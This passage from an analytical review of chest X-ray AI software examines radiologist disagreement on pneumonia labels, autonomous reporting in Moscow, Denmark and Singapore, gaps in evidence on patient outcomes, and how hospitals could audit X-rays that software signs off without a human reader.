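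The three-reader rule does little harm for pneumothorax, but it would be much less reliable for pneumonia. When three readers split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the share of split images is 1.5 times the rate at which pairs disagree. If each reader called half the images positive, the kappa of 0.92 for pneumothorax in CheXthought would mean that pairs disagree on 4% of images and panels of three split on 6%. At the kappa of 0.30 for pneumonia, pairs would disagree on 35% and panels would split on 52%. A pneumonia test set could therefore satisfy the rule even though more than half of its labels depended on a single vote.

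The products also differ in what they show the user:

| Product | Purpose | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| ChestView US | Help a doctor read the X-ray | A box with the name of a finding, such as consolidation |
| qXR-Detect | Help a doctor read the X-ray | A second image that points to suspicious regions |
| EFAI pneumothorax tool | Put urgent cases first | A change in priority, with nothing marked on the X-ray |
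| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | Detect abnormalities | A heat map and a table of results for each finding |
| ChestLink | Report normal X-rays | A finished normal report, or labels and overlays for the radiologist |

None of these displays shows the doctor how much radiologists would disagree. A box marked "consolidation" looks the same whether every radiologist would agree with it or just over half would.

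British radiation regulations require a human to sign every report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal there, despite ChestLink's European certification. FDA decisions in 2026 also kept a doctor in charge. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that the FDA cleared a new detection aid built on a large general-purpose imaging model. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes software that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. The FDA gave it breakthrough status, which speeds up review but is not a clearance.

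### Results from systems in use

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that separates normal from abnormal X-rays. Only two were prospective, meaning planned before the images were collected. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low but concluded that the software is ready for clinical use. Several of the reviewers work at the Moscow centre that runs the largest prospective project in the review.

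That project processed 575,549 X-rays, mostly from preventive checks of people without symptoms. The software signed off 54.8% of them, and costs fell by 43.7% over five months. Vasilev reports clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of all the X-rays, which is about 290, or one for every 1,100 signed off.

The review also reports a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false alarms for the Moscow software. The reviewers calculated the counts behind these figures from published percentages, and the counts imply that 45% of the X-rays were abnormal. Elsewhere, the review gives a range of 1% to 20% for abnormal X-rays in preventive screening. With 290 misses, sensitivity would be 99.7% if 20% of the X-rays were abnormal and 95.0% if 1% were. The reference was the radiologists' reports, so an abnormality that both the software and the radiologist missed would not count as a miss.

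The review's average of 42.3% of X-rays signed off also overstates what hospitals can expect. For the Danish and Dutch studies, it uses the share of normal X-rays that the software recognised (28% and 53%) instead of the share of all X-rays that the software signed off (about 8% and 19%). Even within the Danish study, ChestLink correctly signed off 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays but only 6.2% of those from emergency departments.

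ChestLink therefore saves the most work where pneumonia is rarest. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes a clinic in Kaunas that uses the software for routine check-ups of employees and drivers. In an emergency department, where borderline pneumonias are common, ChestLink would leave more than nine in ten X-rays to radiologists.

*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors who used Lunit INSIGHT CXR at a clinic in Singapore. If the software labels an X-ray normal, the doctor can look at it and send the patient home at once. A radiologist still reads it by the next day, and the clinic can recall the patient. X-rays that the software labels abnormal go to a radiologist the same day.

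In ten weeks the software called 410 of 587 X-rays abnormal, and doctors complained that it flagged too much. It also couldn't compare a new X-ray with an earlier one, so it would still flag a consolidation that was clearing up. One doctor said the software's high sensitivity gave her "mental reassurance" when it called an X-ray normal. In the clinic's own validation, 91.3% of the X-rays that the software called normal were normal, but about one in 11 was not, and the radiologist's later reading matters for those patients.

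*Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (2025) reports on software that had processed 157,369 X-rays across 17 healthcare systems in India. Radiologists accept or reject each of its findings, and the developers use those decisions to improve the model. Because the radiologists see the software's findings first, some may accept a borderline finding that they would not have reported themselves. The recorded agreement would then be higher than if they had read the X-rays independently, and the next version of the model would be trained on those decisions.

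### Few studies measure what happens to patients

Vasilev and colleagues' review gives accuracy for all 11 studies, time savings for one and costs for one, but nothing on deaths, complications or antibiotic use. Other studies also don't report patient outcomes. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) was a prospective study in which junior radiologists drafted reports with or without AI, and its main outcomes were report quality, experts' preferences, agreement and reading time. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a study in which AI helped find 209 undiagnosed cancers in nearly 500,000 routine X-rays, but this count doesn't show how many of those patients lived longer as a result.

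The OPTIMACT comparison of CT and X-ray suggested that better detection doesn't guarantee better health. A difference in patients' health would also be hard to detect in a trial of software that signs off X-rays, because serious misses are rare. At the Moscow rate, 10,000 signed-off X-rays would include about nine clinically significant discrepancies.

Breast screening has stronger evidence. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) cites two trials in which AI support cut human reading by 44% and 46% with equivalent diagnostic performance. A radiologist remained responsible in both trials, so neither tested reporting without a human. According to the paper, autonomous reporting is not yet widely used.

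### What the data miss when no one re-reads an X-ray

Once software signs off X-rays that no radiologist sees, a hospital can no longer calculate the software's sensitivity. Suppose it signs off 3,000 of 10,000 X-rays, and radiologists find 1,500 abnormal ones among the other 7,000. The hospital's records look the same in all three of these cases:

| Abnormal X-rays among the 3,000 signed off | Software's true sensitivity |
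|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 60 | 96.2% |
| 150 | 90.9% |

Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals usually catch errors by comparing readings, which is impossible if there is only one. They expect adverse-event reports to be too rare to replace this comparison, and propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of the signed-off X-rays. The sample has to be large, because if radiologists re-read *n* X-rays and find no misses, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a miss rate of one in 1,000 or higher would take about 3,000 re-readings without a miss.

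For borderline pneumonia, even that would measure only whether another radiologist agrees with the software. Experienced readers contradict themselves on faint shadows, and the Danish patient's routine report contained the same error as ChestLink's. To find such errors, a hospital would have to check which patients had a CT scan, returned or started antibiotics in the following days. It would still miss anyone who went to a different hospital.

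Radiologists' judgement may also change. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray will become less sure what one looks like, and that their thresholds will shift. The same faint haze could then get a different label from one year to the next, and the change would be hard to notice unless radiologists re-read a fixed set of X-rays.

Automatic reports also end up in the archives from which developers extract training labels. A "normal" report generated by software would look like a radiologist's opinion, and a new model could learn the old one's mistakes. Nash and colleagues want hospitals to mark such reports as AI-generated so that patients know and can opt out. The same mark would let developers exclude these reports from the training data.
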